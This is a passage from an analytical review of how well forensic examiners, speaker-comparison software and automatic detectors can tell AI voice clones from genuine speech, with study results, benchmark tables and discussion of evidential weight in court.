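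Most listening tests ask whether a voice sounds natural, but a relative or colleague in court has to say whether it sounds like a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) notes that earlier studies did not test this and did not use the best commercial clones. An eye-tracking experiment by Justin Lo of Lancaster University, also among the 2026 abstracts, suggests that listeners can quickly take a clone for the real voice. Twenty people learned four voices, each paired with a cartoon alien, and then heard real and converted sentences. At first they looked towards the matching alien about equally for both. By the end they had correctly rejected only 30 per cent of the converted sentences, although they had also recognised only 40 per cent of the real ones.

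### Experts beside ordinary listeners

Few studies allow a direct comparison between forensic examiners and ordinary listeners. Malinka and colleagues gave their two Czech examiners the same English recordings that Milan Šalko and others had played to 82 ordinary listeners. Both groups are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a listener catches most of the fakes and raises few false alarms.

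| Fake | 82 ordinary listeners | Two examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording, YourTTS (2022) | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Whole recording, ElevenLabs (2024) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| One sentence in four, YourTTS | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| One sentence in four, ElevenLabs | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Almost anyone could hear that the older YourTTS recordings were fake. The examiners did clearly better than the public on complete ElevenLabs recordings, the comparison closest to a modern forged call. They did barely better than the public on single ElevenLabs sentences, and worse on single YourTTS sentences.

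Two examiners are too few for a firm conclusion, and English was their second language. They also had no reference recording or measuring software, so the task tested their listening rather than the methods of the York group or Yang and colleagues. The result does suggest that a phonetician's training alone is not enough to tell a cloned voice from a real one, and that an expert opinion based just on listening deserves only modestly more trust than a layperson's.

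A detector did much better in Müller and Choong's game, where it was right 94.5 per cent of the time. Müller works partly for the detection company Resemble AI. Müller and Choong warn that detectors perform poorly on speech from synthesis systems they were not trained on.

### What a phonetic finding is worth in court

The best argument for phonetic analysis is that other people can check it. An examiner can play the word "bath" from both recordings, show where the formants lie and explain what the tongue would have had to do to produce them. The other side's expert can measure the same word and disagree. A detector usually gives little more than a score. Yang and colleagues argue that current detectors should not serve as primary evidence in court, because they are opaque and make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. Although they were proposing an alternative, their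 complaint about opacity is fair.

However, an explanation that is easy to follow can still be wrong. A jury may find testimony about a misplaced vowel more convincing than its error rate justifies, and nobody knows the error rate for most of these phonetic features.

Supporters also argue that a phonetician does not need examples from the system that made the clone. This is an advantage over software that learns from examples. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise clones from the broad shape of their spectrum. On new clips from its own dataset, 98 per cent of the recordings it flagged were clones. On 24 recordings from another source, half of them clones, only 50 per cent of those it flagged were clones, no better than flagging everything.

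The advantage applies only to the simplest kind of phonetic analysis, in which an examiner checks whether the questioned speech fits the person's known habits. Calculating likelihood ratios, as Yang and colleagues do, also requires a model of fake speech. An examiner could build one by cloning the speaker's voice, but would have to guess which system the forger used, and a different system may make different mistakes. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes from recent studies that the differences between real and synthetic speech vary with the speaker, the surrounding sounds and the system, and that synthetic speech has no single acoustic signature.

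In the simple comparison, a mismatch does not show that a machine was involved. If a recording said to be of a Scotsman contains an extra "r" in "law and order", somebody may have converted an Englishman's voice, or an Englishman may have been speaking. The speaker may even be the Scotsman himself, if he has lived in London for twenty years and changes his accent on the telephone. Implausible formants or a pitch jump that no larynx could make would point more directly to synthesis, though bad compression can also distort formants.

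To measure how strongly an accent mismatch points to cloning, an examiner would need to know how often it occurs in clones and in the genuine speech of comparable people. Suppose, using invented figures, that clones of Yorkshiremen used the southern vowel in "bath" in half of formal calls, and real Yorkshiremen did so in one in twenty. The finding would then be ten times as probable for a clone as for a genuine recording. Four Yorkshire speakers are far too few to provide real figures. Gibb-Reid, Wormald and Hughes acknowledge that their method does not yet account for how typical a feature is.

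Natural variation can also lead an examiner to mistake genuine speech for synthetic. One of the two Czech examiners labelled 11 of 16 genuine Czech sentences synthetic, though with little confidence. The listening test had primed the examiner to expect fakes, but a phonetician in a real case also knows that somebody has alleged cloning.

All these findings can go out of date. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) notes that many differences in timing, pauses and the blending of neighbouring sounds have become less pronounced as synthesis has improved, though they still carry some information. Developers also have good reason to fix an accent that drifts, because their customers hear it too. A laboratory that relies on the York findings would have to repeat the test whenever a widely used system changes, using clones from the new version. For a disputed call, it would also have to send those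 clones down a telephone line before testing them.

Finding no sign of cloning is the hardest result to use. If the vowels, pitch and breathing all fit the reference recording, the speaker may be genuine, or the clone may be good. How strongly this result counts against cloning depends on how often examiners detect current clones in recordings of the same length and quality, and the studies so far are not enough to establish that rate.

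## Does a match in speaker comparison show that the person spoke?

A phonetician looking for signs of cloning concentrates on differences between the questioned speech and the person's known speech. In an ordinary speaker comparison, similarities matter just as much, and strong ones support the conclusion that the same person speaks in both recordings. The Delhi laboratory may well find that the caller sounds very like Nitin Naresh. That would be good evidence against the theory that another man made the call in his natural voice, but almost no evidence against Naresh's suggestion that somebody cloned his voice.

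### The two hypotheses

OSAC, the forensic standards committees that NIST hosts, describes the task in its *Standard Guide for Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* as judging whether the speakers are likely to be the same or different. The examiner first checks that the recordings contain enough comparable speech, because a difference in recording conditions can hide a difference between speakers or be mistaken for one (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019, *Introduction to forensic voice comparison*).

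The examiner then weighs how similar the voices are and how unusual the shared features are. If both recordings have an average pitch of 120 Hz, that means little, because many men speak at about that pitch. A rare way of pronouncing "s" in both recordings would mean much more. The likelihood ratio accounts for both, because its different-speaker hypothesis is that the questioned speaker is somebody else from the relevant population, such as men with the same language and accent.

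Some examiners rely on listening and measurement, and others add software. The software usually reduces each recording to a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding, and scores how similar the two lists are. It converts this score into a likelihood ratio using scores from pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. If one in ten same-speaker pairs gets about the same score as the pair in question, but only one in a thousand different-speaker pairs does, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100.

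All the recordings behind that calculation contain ordinary human speech, so the figure of 100 measures how well the score separates one human from another. To compare "Naresh spoke" with "a model imitated Naresh", the examiner would need to know how often clones of a person score that high against the person's real voice. If one clone in twelve scores that high, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.083, or about 1.2. The better the clone, the closer this ratio gets to 1. Some cloning systems also start from a speaker embedding, so they are designed to reproduce much the same voice characteristics that the comparison software measures.

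Listeners can also recognise a person's voice without noticing that it is cloned. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites an experiment with clones of more than 200 people. Listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker in about 80 per cent of trials, but correctly identified recordings as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

A court may find this hard to accept if it thinks of a voice as a kind of fingerprint. The same review reports that the forensic laboratories of the Indian state of Maharashtra describe the voice as having unique characteristics "akin to a fingerprint", and argues that nobody has established any such fixed vocal mark. The professional guidance is not much help either. In the 2026 IAFPA abstracts, Finnian Kelly and Anil Alexander write that examiners still struggle to define their hypotheses correctly. They add that ENFSI's 2015 guidelines on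 automatic speaker recognition need updating, and that the dissolution of NIST's speaker recognition group has held back American standards.

### Two Czech examiners listen for clones

In 2026, Malinka and colleagues at Brno University of Technology reported a study of how practising examiners deal with good voice clones. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely did this kind of casework at the time, and two of them took part.

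The recordings featured nine public figures speaking English and four speaking Czech. Each speaker had five recordings of four sentences each: one genuine, two completely cloned, and two partially cloned, with a single synthetic sentence. One clone of each kind came from the older YourTTS and the other from ElevenLabs v1. Both systems used about three minutes of the person's speech.

The examiners first did the listening test, in which they labelled each sentence genuine or synthetic by ear alone. These are the shares of synthetic sentences that they caught, with both examiners' answers pooled:

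| Synthetic sentences | English | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Complete clones, YourTTS | 94% (68 of 72) | 84% (27 of 32) |
| Complete clones, ElevenLabs | 65% (47 of 72) | 63% (20 of 32) |
| Partial clones, YourTTS | 94% (17 of 18) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Partial clones, ElevenLabs | 39% (7 of 18) | 63% (5 of 8) |

The quality of the newer clones is a better explanation for the fall from 94 to 65 per cent than unfamiliarity with English. Both examiners do their casework in Czech, but detection fell in Czech too, from 84 to 63 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two sets used different speakers.

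The Czech figure of 63 per cent is an average of two very different results. Examiner A identified 4 of the 16 sentences in the complete ElevenLabs clones as synthetic, and Examiner B identified all 16. However, A also recognised all 16 genuine sentences, while B called 11 of them synthetic. B was therefore only about one and a half times as likely to answer "synthetic" for an ElevenLabs sentence as for a genuine one. The partial clones produced the same contrast. A missed three of the four synthetic ElevenLabs sentences, while B identified all four but also called 7 of the 12 genuine sentences around them synthetic.

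In court, an examiner like A might wrongly attribute a forger's clone to the person whose voice was cloned, and an examiner like B might help a caller disown a real threat. But the examiners rated 44 of their 46 wrong answers on the Czech recordings as low certainty and the other two as medium. They had to choose in the test, though in a real case they could have called the result inconclusive.

### The same recordings as casework

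Examiner A then analysed the 20 Czech recordings as in casework, using the usual tools and a separate genuine recording of each speaker as the reference, without access to the earlier answers. The software compared embeddings and returned a likelihood ratio, and the examiner listened, measured pitch, noted any suspicious passages and wrote a conclusion. Malinka and colleagues had told the examiner that some recordings were synthetic and asked them to consider that possibility. The researchers counted a recording as flagged if the conclusion raised synthesis as a possibility, even in a phrase like "synthesis or channel effect".

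| Recordings (four of each) | Likelihood ratio for "same speaker" | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | None |
| Complete clones, YourTTS | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | All four |
| Complete clones, ElevenLabs | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | The first two |
| Partial clones, YourTTS | 215 in one case | All four |
| Partial clones, ElevenLabs | 6.6 to 85.7 | One |

The software did fairly well on the complete YourTTS clones, giving all four likelihood ratios below 1. But a ratio below 1 supports the hypothesis that a different person spoke, so an examiner who had not considered cloning might have reported a human impostor.

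Two of the ElevenLabs clones, at 32.7 and 14.9, received more support than the weakest genuine recording, at 3.1, and were not flagged. Any cut-off low enough to accept that genuine recording would also have accepted three of the four complete ElevenLabs clones. The clone at 32.7 had an average pitch of 114 Hz, against 88 Hz in the reference. The examiner could measure this difference, but given the usual variation in people's pitch, it did not lead to a flag.

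The study shows that this failure can happen but not how often. Only one of its two examiners did the casework, and the four speakers were chosen partly because enough of their speech was publicly available. The researchers did not inspect how the comparison software was calibrated. Detection was probably easier than in routine work because the examiner knew to look for clones and the recordings were clean, at 44,100 samples a second, which made them easier to examine than a telephone call. However, a real case may include much more than four sentences, and a longer clone is more likely to contain a mistake. The ElevenLabs clones date from 2024, and clones from newer systems are likely to be harder to detect.

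### One synthetic sentence in a whole-recording score

The partial clones show a separate weakness. Embedding software pools its measurements over the whole recording, so the genuine speech can mask a single synthetic sentence. As a simplified example, if three genuine sentences each have a similarity of 0.70 to the reference and one synthetic sentence has 0.50, the average is 0.65, which could easily be within the normal range for the real speaker. A good clone would lower the average even less.

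This is consistent with the likelihood ratios for the ElevenLabs partial clones, which ran from 6.6 to 85.7, all within the range of the genuine recordings. The YourTTS partial clone with a ratio of 215 would have looked like excellent evidence of identity if the examiner had not heard something wrong between the 13th and 17th seconds and let that override the ratio. In all, the examiner noted a suspicious passage in five of the eight partial clones and flagged all five.

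Longer recordings make the dilution worse. In a 12-minute call like the one in Delhi, a five-second synthetic sentence is less than 1 per cent of the audio. An examiner could score each passage separately, but the studied workflow had no way to do this. Short passages also give unreliable embeddings, because the result depends heavily on which sounds occur in them.

### Clones in other comparison software

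Other tests of comparison software are small, but their results are similar. Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander ran clones they had made with Qwen3-TTS through VOCALISE, their company's speaker comparison software. The clones spoke the same words as the person's genuine recordings. In the IAFPA abstracts, they show results for only one speaker, whose clones' scores overlapped heavily with those of the genuine recordings. The researchers conclude that deepfake detection should be part of every forensic analysis. Their company also sells a detector, so it benefits from that advice, but not from showing that its comparison software accepts clones.

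Roegner, Werner and Braun, in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, used a different product, Phonexia Voice Inspector. ("ASR" here means automatic speaker recognition.) They recorded one German man over three days and made 60 clones of him, 30 with ElevenLabs and 30 with Zonos, an open-source model. The software judged the clone to be a different speaker in 81 per cent of 300 comparisons, which sounds reassuring until one looks at how the comparisons were set up:

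| How the software used the four genuine reference samples | ElevenLabs clones rejected | Zonos clones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Each sample separately (240 comparisons) | 100% | 90% |
| All four together (60 comparisons) | 50% | 0% |

With the four samples pooled, the software accepted every Zonos clone, probably because a model built from several recordings allows for more variation in the speaker's voice and so is more likely to accept an imitation. This is awkward because examiners normally want as much reference speech as they can get. The software also accepted all the genuine recordings, but there were only ten such comparisons.

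Roegner and colleagues also found that two clones made from the same material could get opposite results. A forger can therefore generate thirty versions, run them through comparison software and keep the one that scores best.

The forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie use another system, FORENSIA. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, its equal error rate rose from 6 per cent with only genuine speech to 20 per cent when genuine recordings were compared with clones. The paper does not specify whether a clone paired with its target counted as the same speaker or a different one, so the 20 per cent could reflect either clones that matched their targets or clones that did not. The test also had only 24 recordings, and FORENSIA uses an older kind of embedding.

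### Using the reference speech to test origin

Speaker comparison requires genuine recordings of the person concerned, and researchers have tried to use such recordings to detect synthetic speech as well. In person-of-interest detection, software builds a profile of one person from genuine recordings and classifies a questioned recording as synthetic if it differs too much from the profile. The method suits politicians and other public figures, because many recordings of them are available.

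*Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) describes the simplest version. The software computes an embedding for each reference recording, finds the one closest to the questioned recording and rejects the questioned recording if the two are not similar enough. This is speaker comparison with non-matches labelled as fake, and like other speaker comparison, it can miss a very close imitation. It needs no examples of fakes, so a new cloning system does not immediately make its training out of date. But embeddings from large pre-trained models may reflect the microphone or the room in the reference recordings rather than the speaker.

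A more promising version checks individual speech sounds. A clone can match a person's voice on average and still get certain sounds wrong, as Yang and colleagues found with vowels. Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, automated this idea in four steps:

1. One neural network divides the speech into phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and discards silence.
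2. A second network turns each phoneme into a list of 768 numbers.
3. The software does this for 100 genuine utterances and stores the results by phoneme, so that the profile contains many examples of the person's "ee", "t" and so on.
4. It compares each phoneme in the questioned recording with the closest example of the same phoneme in the profile, and averages the distances.

If a short recording has four phonemes at distances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.08, the average is 0.15, and the software can show that the third phoneme fits worst. The examiner can then play that sound to a court. The court cannot get a physical explanation, though, because the tongue's position cannot be determined from a distance between two lists of 768 numbers.

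Salvi and colleagues compared this with a baseline that uses one embedding for the whole recording. These are the equal error rates, in per cent, on four English collections:

| Collection | Whole recording | Phoneme by phoneme |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 6.8 | 25.8 |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians) | 30.9 | 27.5 |
| Purdue (five cloning methods, including ElevenLabs) | 26.5 | 17.6 |
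| TIMIT-TTS | 21.3 | 23.6 |

The phoneme method performed clearly better on one collection and much worse on another. Salvi and colleagues attribute the poor ASVspoof result to its short clips, many of which left less than a second of usable speech. Even the best error rate, 17.6 per cent, is weak for a criminal case. At that setting the software would flag 82.4 per cent of clones and 17.6 per cent of genuine clips, so a flag would be less than five times as probable for a clone as for a genuine recording.

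Background noise 15 decibels below the speech raised the method's average error rate by 0.7 percentage points and the baseline's by 8.7. Ordinary MP3 compression had a small effect on both. Salvi and colleagues used clean reference recordings throughout and did not test telephone calls or re-recorded clones.

*Profiling the Voice* (2026) reports much lower error rates with a related method from Wuhan University. The method fits a statistical model of how the person usually says each phoneme, gives most weight to the 12 phonemes that the person pronounces most consistently, and adds a score for the voice as a whole. The equal error rate was 11.4 per cent on a new collection of ten Chinese public figures and 7.2 per cent on an English one. The best general-purpose detectors had an equal error rate of about 40 per cent on the same material.

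That comparison overstates the gain from the method. The underlying network had already learned from fake speech, so this version does depend partly on examples of fakes. Without a personal profile, the same network had error rates of 21.1 and 14.0 per cent. The profile therefore roughly halved the errors, a much smaller gain than the one from 40 per cent. To remove interviewers and other voices from the Chinese collection, the researchers discarded clips whose embeddings differed too much from the target's. This would also have removed some of the person's own unusual speech, such as shouting, which is the kind of genuine recording that a detector might wrongly call fake.

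### The reference speech a case would need

The amount of speech needed is manageable. Salvi and colleagues' 100 utterances would be a little over eight minutes at five seconds each, and *Profiling the Voice* used about four minutes per person on average for the Chinese speakers. Matching the recording conditions is harder. In these experiments the reference clips and the genuine test clips came from the same collections, but in a case the questioned recording may be a phone call and the reference a police interview. The telephone line could then make a genuine call look like a clone. Language matters too, since Salvi and colleagues tested only English and the Wuhan researchers only English and Mandarin.

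The meaning of a distance also depends on how much the person's speech normally varies, so 0.15 may be ordinary for one speaker and unusual for another. Le Roux, Cuccovillo and Aichroth (2025), in *Calibrating POI-based Synthetic Speech Detection*, worked on this problem with a system that adjusts its own scores using statistics from the recordings, and they report strong results across several datasets. An examiner would still have to test such a system on recordings like those in the case.

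In a disputed case, unlike in research on celebrity recordings, the person who says "that was a clone" often supplies the reference speech. If he alters his accent or speaks unnaturally while the laboratory records him, a genuine call will differ from the reference and may look synthetic. Recordings made before the dispute avoid this problem, if someone can show that they are genuine too.

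## How reliable are automatic detectors on real recordings?

Methods that check speech against one person's habits need good recordings of that person. A general-purpose detector needs only the questioned file, so anyone with a copy of the Delhi recording could run one in minutes. The reliability of the result depends heavily on the recording. The leading detectors have equal error rates of 1 to 3 per cent on the main public leaderboard, but the best general detectors had a rate of about 40 per cent on the Wuhan researchers' clips of Chinese public figures.

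### How a detector turns sound into a verdict

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, describe a typical detector called Wav2Vec-SCL. Its first part is XLS-R, a large network trained on unlabelled speech in 128 languages. In training, the developers hide a moment of a recording and the network has to pick the true content from a set of decoys. To do this well, it has to capture a great deal about how speech sounds. The detector uses XLS-R to turn a recording into features, which are long lists of numbers describing each moment.

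The second part is a small classifier, which learns from recordings labelled real or synthetic. The developers give it equal numbers of each and add noise, echo and compression to both, so that it does not learn to treat noisy recordings as fake. It gives each new recording a score for "synthetic", and the software reports a fake if the score is above a threshold. The software reports a recording that scores 0.8 as fake if the threshold is 0.5, but as genuine if it is 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through.

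Some newer detectors are language models that accept audio. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) prompt their model to say whether a recording is genuine, then compare the probabilities it assigns to two answer sentences, one for genuine and one for fake. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and a recording that scores above zero counts as fake.

General-purpose audio models are no substitute for dedicated detectors. Xiao and Dang asked six of them whether recordings were fake, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 52.1 to 64.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Someone who uploads a disputed call to an ordinary AI assistant to find out whether it is fake will learn very little.

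A classifier learns from training data which differences between real and synthetic speech to use, and these are often odd ones. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* reviews studies in which detectors relied on silent intervals, very low and very high frequencies, or background noise. Some detectors performed much worse when researchers removed the silences. These cues are by-products of synthesis, unlike a watermark, which a service embeds on purpose.

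### Benchmark results

The leaderboard, introduced in *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), scores open and commercial detectors on the same 14 public test sets. One of these is ASVspoof 5, the latest edition of the contest that supplied the fakes for the phonetician's test described earlier. Another is In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet.

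The table gives equal error rates in per cent. The last column uses a single threshold for all 14 sets. The figures come from the leaderboard as it stood on 31 October 2026, except those for VeriSpoof-Plus and Teffic-Audio, which their developers calculated themselves.

| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | ADD 2022, track 1 | All 14 sets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teffic-Audio (commercial) | 1.41 | 1.32 | 7.03 | 1.45 |
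| Modulate VELMA-2 (commercial) | 0.38 | 1.27 | 5.06 | 1.59 |
| VeriSpoof-Plus (open) | 3.40 | 1.90 | 8.65 | 2.14 |
| Hiya Authenticity (commercial) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 12.10 | 2.32 |
| DF-Arena-1B (open) | 17.25 | 0.91 | 22.21 | 9.52 |
| AASIST (open, older) | 35.53 | 43.01 | 47.92 | 32.77 |

Lower error rates also deserve caution if they come from a small test. A rate of 0.12 per cent on 1,000 samples, for example, means about one mistake, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

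A low error rate on a public test set is also easier to get than it looks, because it can depend heavily on the training data. The ASVspoof 5 data are now freely available (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025), and commercial companies do not disclose what they train on (Xiao and Dang). Xiao and Dang built two versions of their own model. When they added training data from the Fake-or-Real collection, the error fell from 5.39 to 0.09 per cent on that collection's test portion and from 4.97 to 0.12 per cent on the Codecfake set. The error on ASVspoof 5, which now made up a much smaller share of the training data, rose from 2.59 to 3.40 per cent.

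The equal error rate also makes detectors look better than they would in use, because researchers choose the threshold after the test, using the correct answers, whereas a product's threshold has to be fixed before it is given the recording. Podonos runs a benchmark that scores commercial detectors on current voice-cloning audio and keeps the correct answers private. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), independent results can show how a system performs at its vendor's threshold, how many files it declines to judge, and how its errors divide between missed fakes and false alarms. First place on the Podonos benchmark has changed three times in five rounds, which suggests that any ranking stays current for a few months at most.

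### Speech unlike the training data

Detectors perform much worse on speech that differs from their training data. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reports on detectors trained only on ASVspoof 5. One accepted 59.43 per cent of the fakes in the 2019 edition as genuine, and another accepted 61.72 per cent of the fakes in In-the-Wild. The 2019 fakes are older and cruder than those in ASVspoof 5, so the detector missed them because they were unfamiliar rather than too good.

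Detectors can also mistake genuine speech for fake. In *What Counts as Real?* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2026), a version of the detector DF-Arena-1B was about 99 per cent accurate on speech like its training data. On genuine speech from ASVspoof 5, it was 0.1 per cent accurate because it labelled nearly everything fake.

Fakes from the internet give a rough idea of what examiners might receive. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a test on such material in which the area under the curve for audio detectors fell by about half, which would leave even an excellent detector close to guessing. Detectors do much better when they are trained on similar material. Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fake Speech Wild*, collected 254 hours of real and fake speech from social media, and detectors trained on some of it reached an average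 error of 3.54 per cent.

### Can training data ever cover the real world?

Berisha and colleagues argue that this kind of catching up cannot work in the long run. Recordings vary in device, room, codec, platform processing, speaking style, language, accent and cloning tool. The researchers multiply the number of settings in each of these dimensions to get the number of combinations that training data would have to cover. With only five settings in each of the eight dimensions, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and 100 recordings of each would come to 39 million. One new cloning tool adds another 78,125 combinations. Because the number of recordings needed grows multiplicatively, collection falls further behind, and they call the widening gap "coverage debt". They consider the worst case more important than the average because attackers can look for combinations the training data doesn't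 cover.

Berisha and colleagues take their evidence from *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025), which paired more than 160 sets of fakes with nine sets of genuine speech and measured the error for every pair. They regrouped the results for Wav2Vec-SCL, the strongest detector in that study. Errors were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and sharply higher for 2024. They were lowest when the genuine speech was read aloud and highest when it came from meetings, interviews and social media, which are much closer to a disputed phone call.

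The multiplication is the weakest step because it assumes that a detector must be trained on every combination, when some effects probably carry over from one to another. If a codec distorts Scottish and Yorkshire speech in similar ways, the detector doesn't need to learn that distortion twice. In the extreme case, where no setting changed the effect of any other, training would need to cover 40 settings instead of 390,625 combinations.

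Newer results support this objection. Xiao and Dang's smaller model had an error of 0.24 per cent on a collection in seven languages that was almost entirely new to it. Their larger model was right 99.4 per cent of the time on speech from generators they had kept out of training. So "won't generalize" is too strong as a claim about averages, and Berisha and colleagues based it mainly on one detector and on fakes from 2024 or earlier.

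The claim about worst cases is better supported. With a single threshold across 16 tests, the larger VeriSpoof model had an overall error of 4.04 per cent, but it called 92.9 per cent of the genuine Russian audiobook recordings fake. This failure can't be seen from the overall figure, and the developers found it only because they had Russian recordings to test.

Berisha and colleagues also argue that real and synthetic speech increasingly overlap, so some errors will remain however much data anyone collects. This is plausible, but their experiment does not measure the overlap, and they say the experiment mainly illustrates gaps in coverage. An unavoidable error rate of 0.1 per cent would have very different consequences for a court than one of 20 per cent, and nobody has shown which is closer to the true rate for a 12-minute call.

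### Compression, noise and re-recording

Ordinary compression does little harm until it becomes severe. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measured a baseline detector on In-the-Wild after various kinds of compression:

| Version of the In-the-Wild clips | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.28% |
| Conventional compression, 48 kilobits a second | 8.02% |
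| Conventional compression, 24 kilobits a second | 10.94% |
| Conventional compression, 12 kilobits a second | 25.13% |
| Neural codec, DAC | 8.65% |
| Neural codec, SNAC | 36.87% |
| Neural codec, WavTokenizer | 43.31% |

A neural codec compresses sound with one neural network and rebuilds it with another. These codecs vary so widely that an examiner can learn little from a detector's result on one about how it will perform on another.

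Vendors report much smaller losses in accuracy. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an error of 0.35 per cent on ASVspoof 5 clips compressed with MP3 and then with the neural codec EnCodec, and says that the detector catches a clone sent over WhatsApp as reliably as one in a clean file. The company tested its own product, and the codec combination only approximates the effects of sharing audio across platforms.

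Noise and reverberation can also make detectors less accurate. VeriSpoof-Plus had an error rate of 0.18 per cent on a sample of ASVspoof 2019, and 5.65 per cent on copies with added noise, reverberation and compression. On another collection, LibriSeVoc, its error rate rose from zero to 7.72 per cent.

Even trivial changes to a recording can shift a detector's score. At one stage of development, adding half a second of digital silence made the VeriSpoof model classify 12.4 per cent of genuine ASVspoof 5 clips as fake. Raising the volume by 10 decibels, so that the peaks clipped, made it classify 15.6 per cent as fake. Xiao and Dang reduced these figures to 4.0 and 8.4 per cent by applying the same changes to real and fake speech during training. An examiner who trims, amplifies or pads a file before running a detector may therefore change the result.

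Resemble AI tested six open-source detectors on audio re-recorded through 109 pairings of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7 per cent before re-recording to 18.2 per cent after it. Retraining with simulated room echo lowered the rate after re-recording to 11.0 per cent. A detector with an equal error rate of 4.7 per cent is about 20 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine recording, compared with only four and a half times at 18.2 per cent.

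### Why detectors flag genuine speech

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes false alarms as a fundamental difficulty, since every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. The false alarm rate can be low on average but very high for one kind of recording, as with the Russian audiobooks.

The model could still separate real speech from fake within each language in that collection, including Russian, with an error below 2 per cent at a suitable threshold. Suppose, with invented scores, that genuine English speech scores around −5 and English fakes around +5, so that zero is a good threshold. If genuine Russian speech scores around +2 and Russian fakes around +9, the fakes still score higher, but with a threshold of zero the model would label all the Russian speech as fake. A threshold of +5 would work well for Russian but badly for English.

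In the same collection, the model also wrongly flagged 32.2 per cent of the genuine Spanish recordings and 15.4 per cent of the genuine Arabic ones. The smaller version, trained on far less data, flagged at most 3.1 per cent of the genuine speech in any language. The extra training data improved most of the benchmark scores but increased false alarms, so a better leaderboard position does not make a detector safer for a person accused of fabricating a recording.

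### Genuine speech that AI has processed

Some genuine speech now passes through a neural network before anybody hears it, because headsets and meeting software suppress noise and restoration programs clean up old or poor recordings. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested how this affects detectors. They took genuine audiobook sentences and synthetic versions that ten text-to-speech systems had generated in the same voices. They processed both kinds in two ways. One program changed the voice quality, making it breathier or creakier, and another, called Sidon, restored the speech. Neither changed the speaker or the words.

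They retrained DF-Arena-1B to sort recordings into four groups instead of two, including examples with altered voice quality. These are the results of one run on ASVspoof 5 speech, with 2,000 recordings of each kind:

| What the recording was | Called genuine | Called genuine, processed | Called fake | Called fake, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,894 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
| Genuine, processed | 0 | 1,317 | 0 | 683 |
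| Fake | 38 | 0 | 1,960 | 2 |
| Fake, processed | 0 | 229 | 0 | 1,771 |

The detector made only two mistakes in 8,000 recordings when recognising processed speech, but it was much worse at telling whether the speech came from a person. A verdict of "fake" was about 18 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine recording when the speech was unprocessed, but only 2.6 times as probable when it was processed.

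Training a detector on one kind of processing did not prepare it for another. A two-way detector trained on altered voice quality recognised as genuine only about 12 per cent of the real speech restored with Sidon. After training on restored speech as well, it recognised 88 per cent. Forensic laboratories often enhance poor recordings to make the words clearer, so they should run any detector before doing so and find out whether somebody else has already enhanced the file.

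### Why a trace of neural processing does not prove fabrication

In *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Luca Cuccovillo and three co-authors argue that such errors occur because most detectors respond to traces of the last stage of synthesis, in which a vocoder or decoder produces the waveform. A neural codec, such as Google's Lyra-V2 or Meta's EnCodec, performs the same stage on real speech, so a genuine recording that has passed through one carries the same sort of trace as a clone.

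In one test, researchers passed only the genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 through several neural codecs and ran recent detectors on the result. The detectors performed markedly worse with every codec except the Descript Audio Codec. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) likewise notes that codec traces appear in both genuine and synthetic audio and can be confused with signs of faking.

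The value of the trace as evidence depends on how common it is in genuine recordings. Suppose that 95 per cent of clones contain it. If only 1 per cent of genuine calls pass through a neural codec and pick up the trace, it is 95 times as likely to appear in a clone as in a genuine call. If half of them do, it is 1.9 times as likely, and if nearly all of them do, the trace has almost no value as evidence. These percentages are invented, and an examiner would have to find out the real share of genuine calls affected on a given phone network or app. A detector that relies on the trace could become unreliable without anyone changing it, because more genuine calls may come to pass through neural codecs.

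Researchers disagree about whether a detector should label genuine speech as fake when it has only been through a neural codec. Several benchmarks label such recordings fake. Xiao and Dang treat a low error on this material as a success, and found that to achieve it the model had to learn which codec had made each fake. Cuccovillo et al. say a good detector should classify the same recordings as natural. That suits a court, which needs to know whether the person said the words. A bank that screens calls on a network without neural codecs might reasonably prefer to have them labelled fake.

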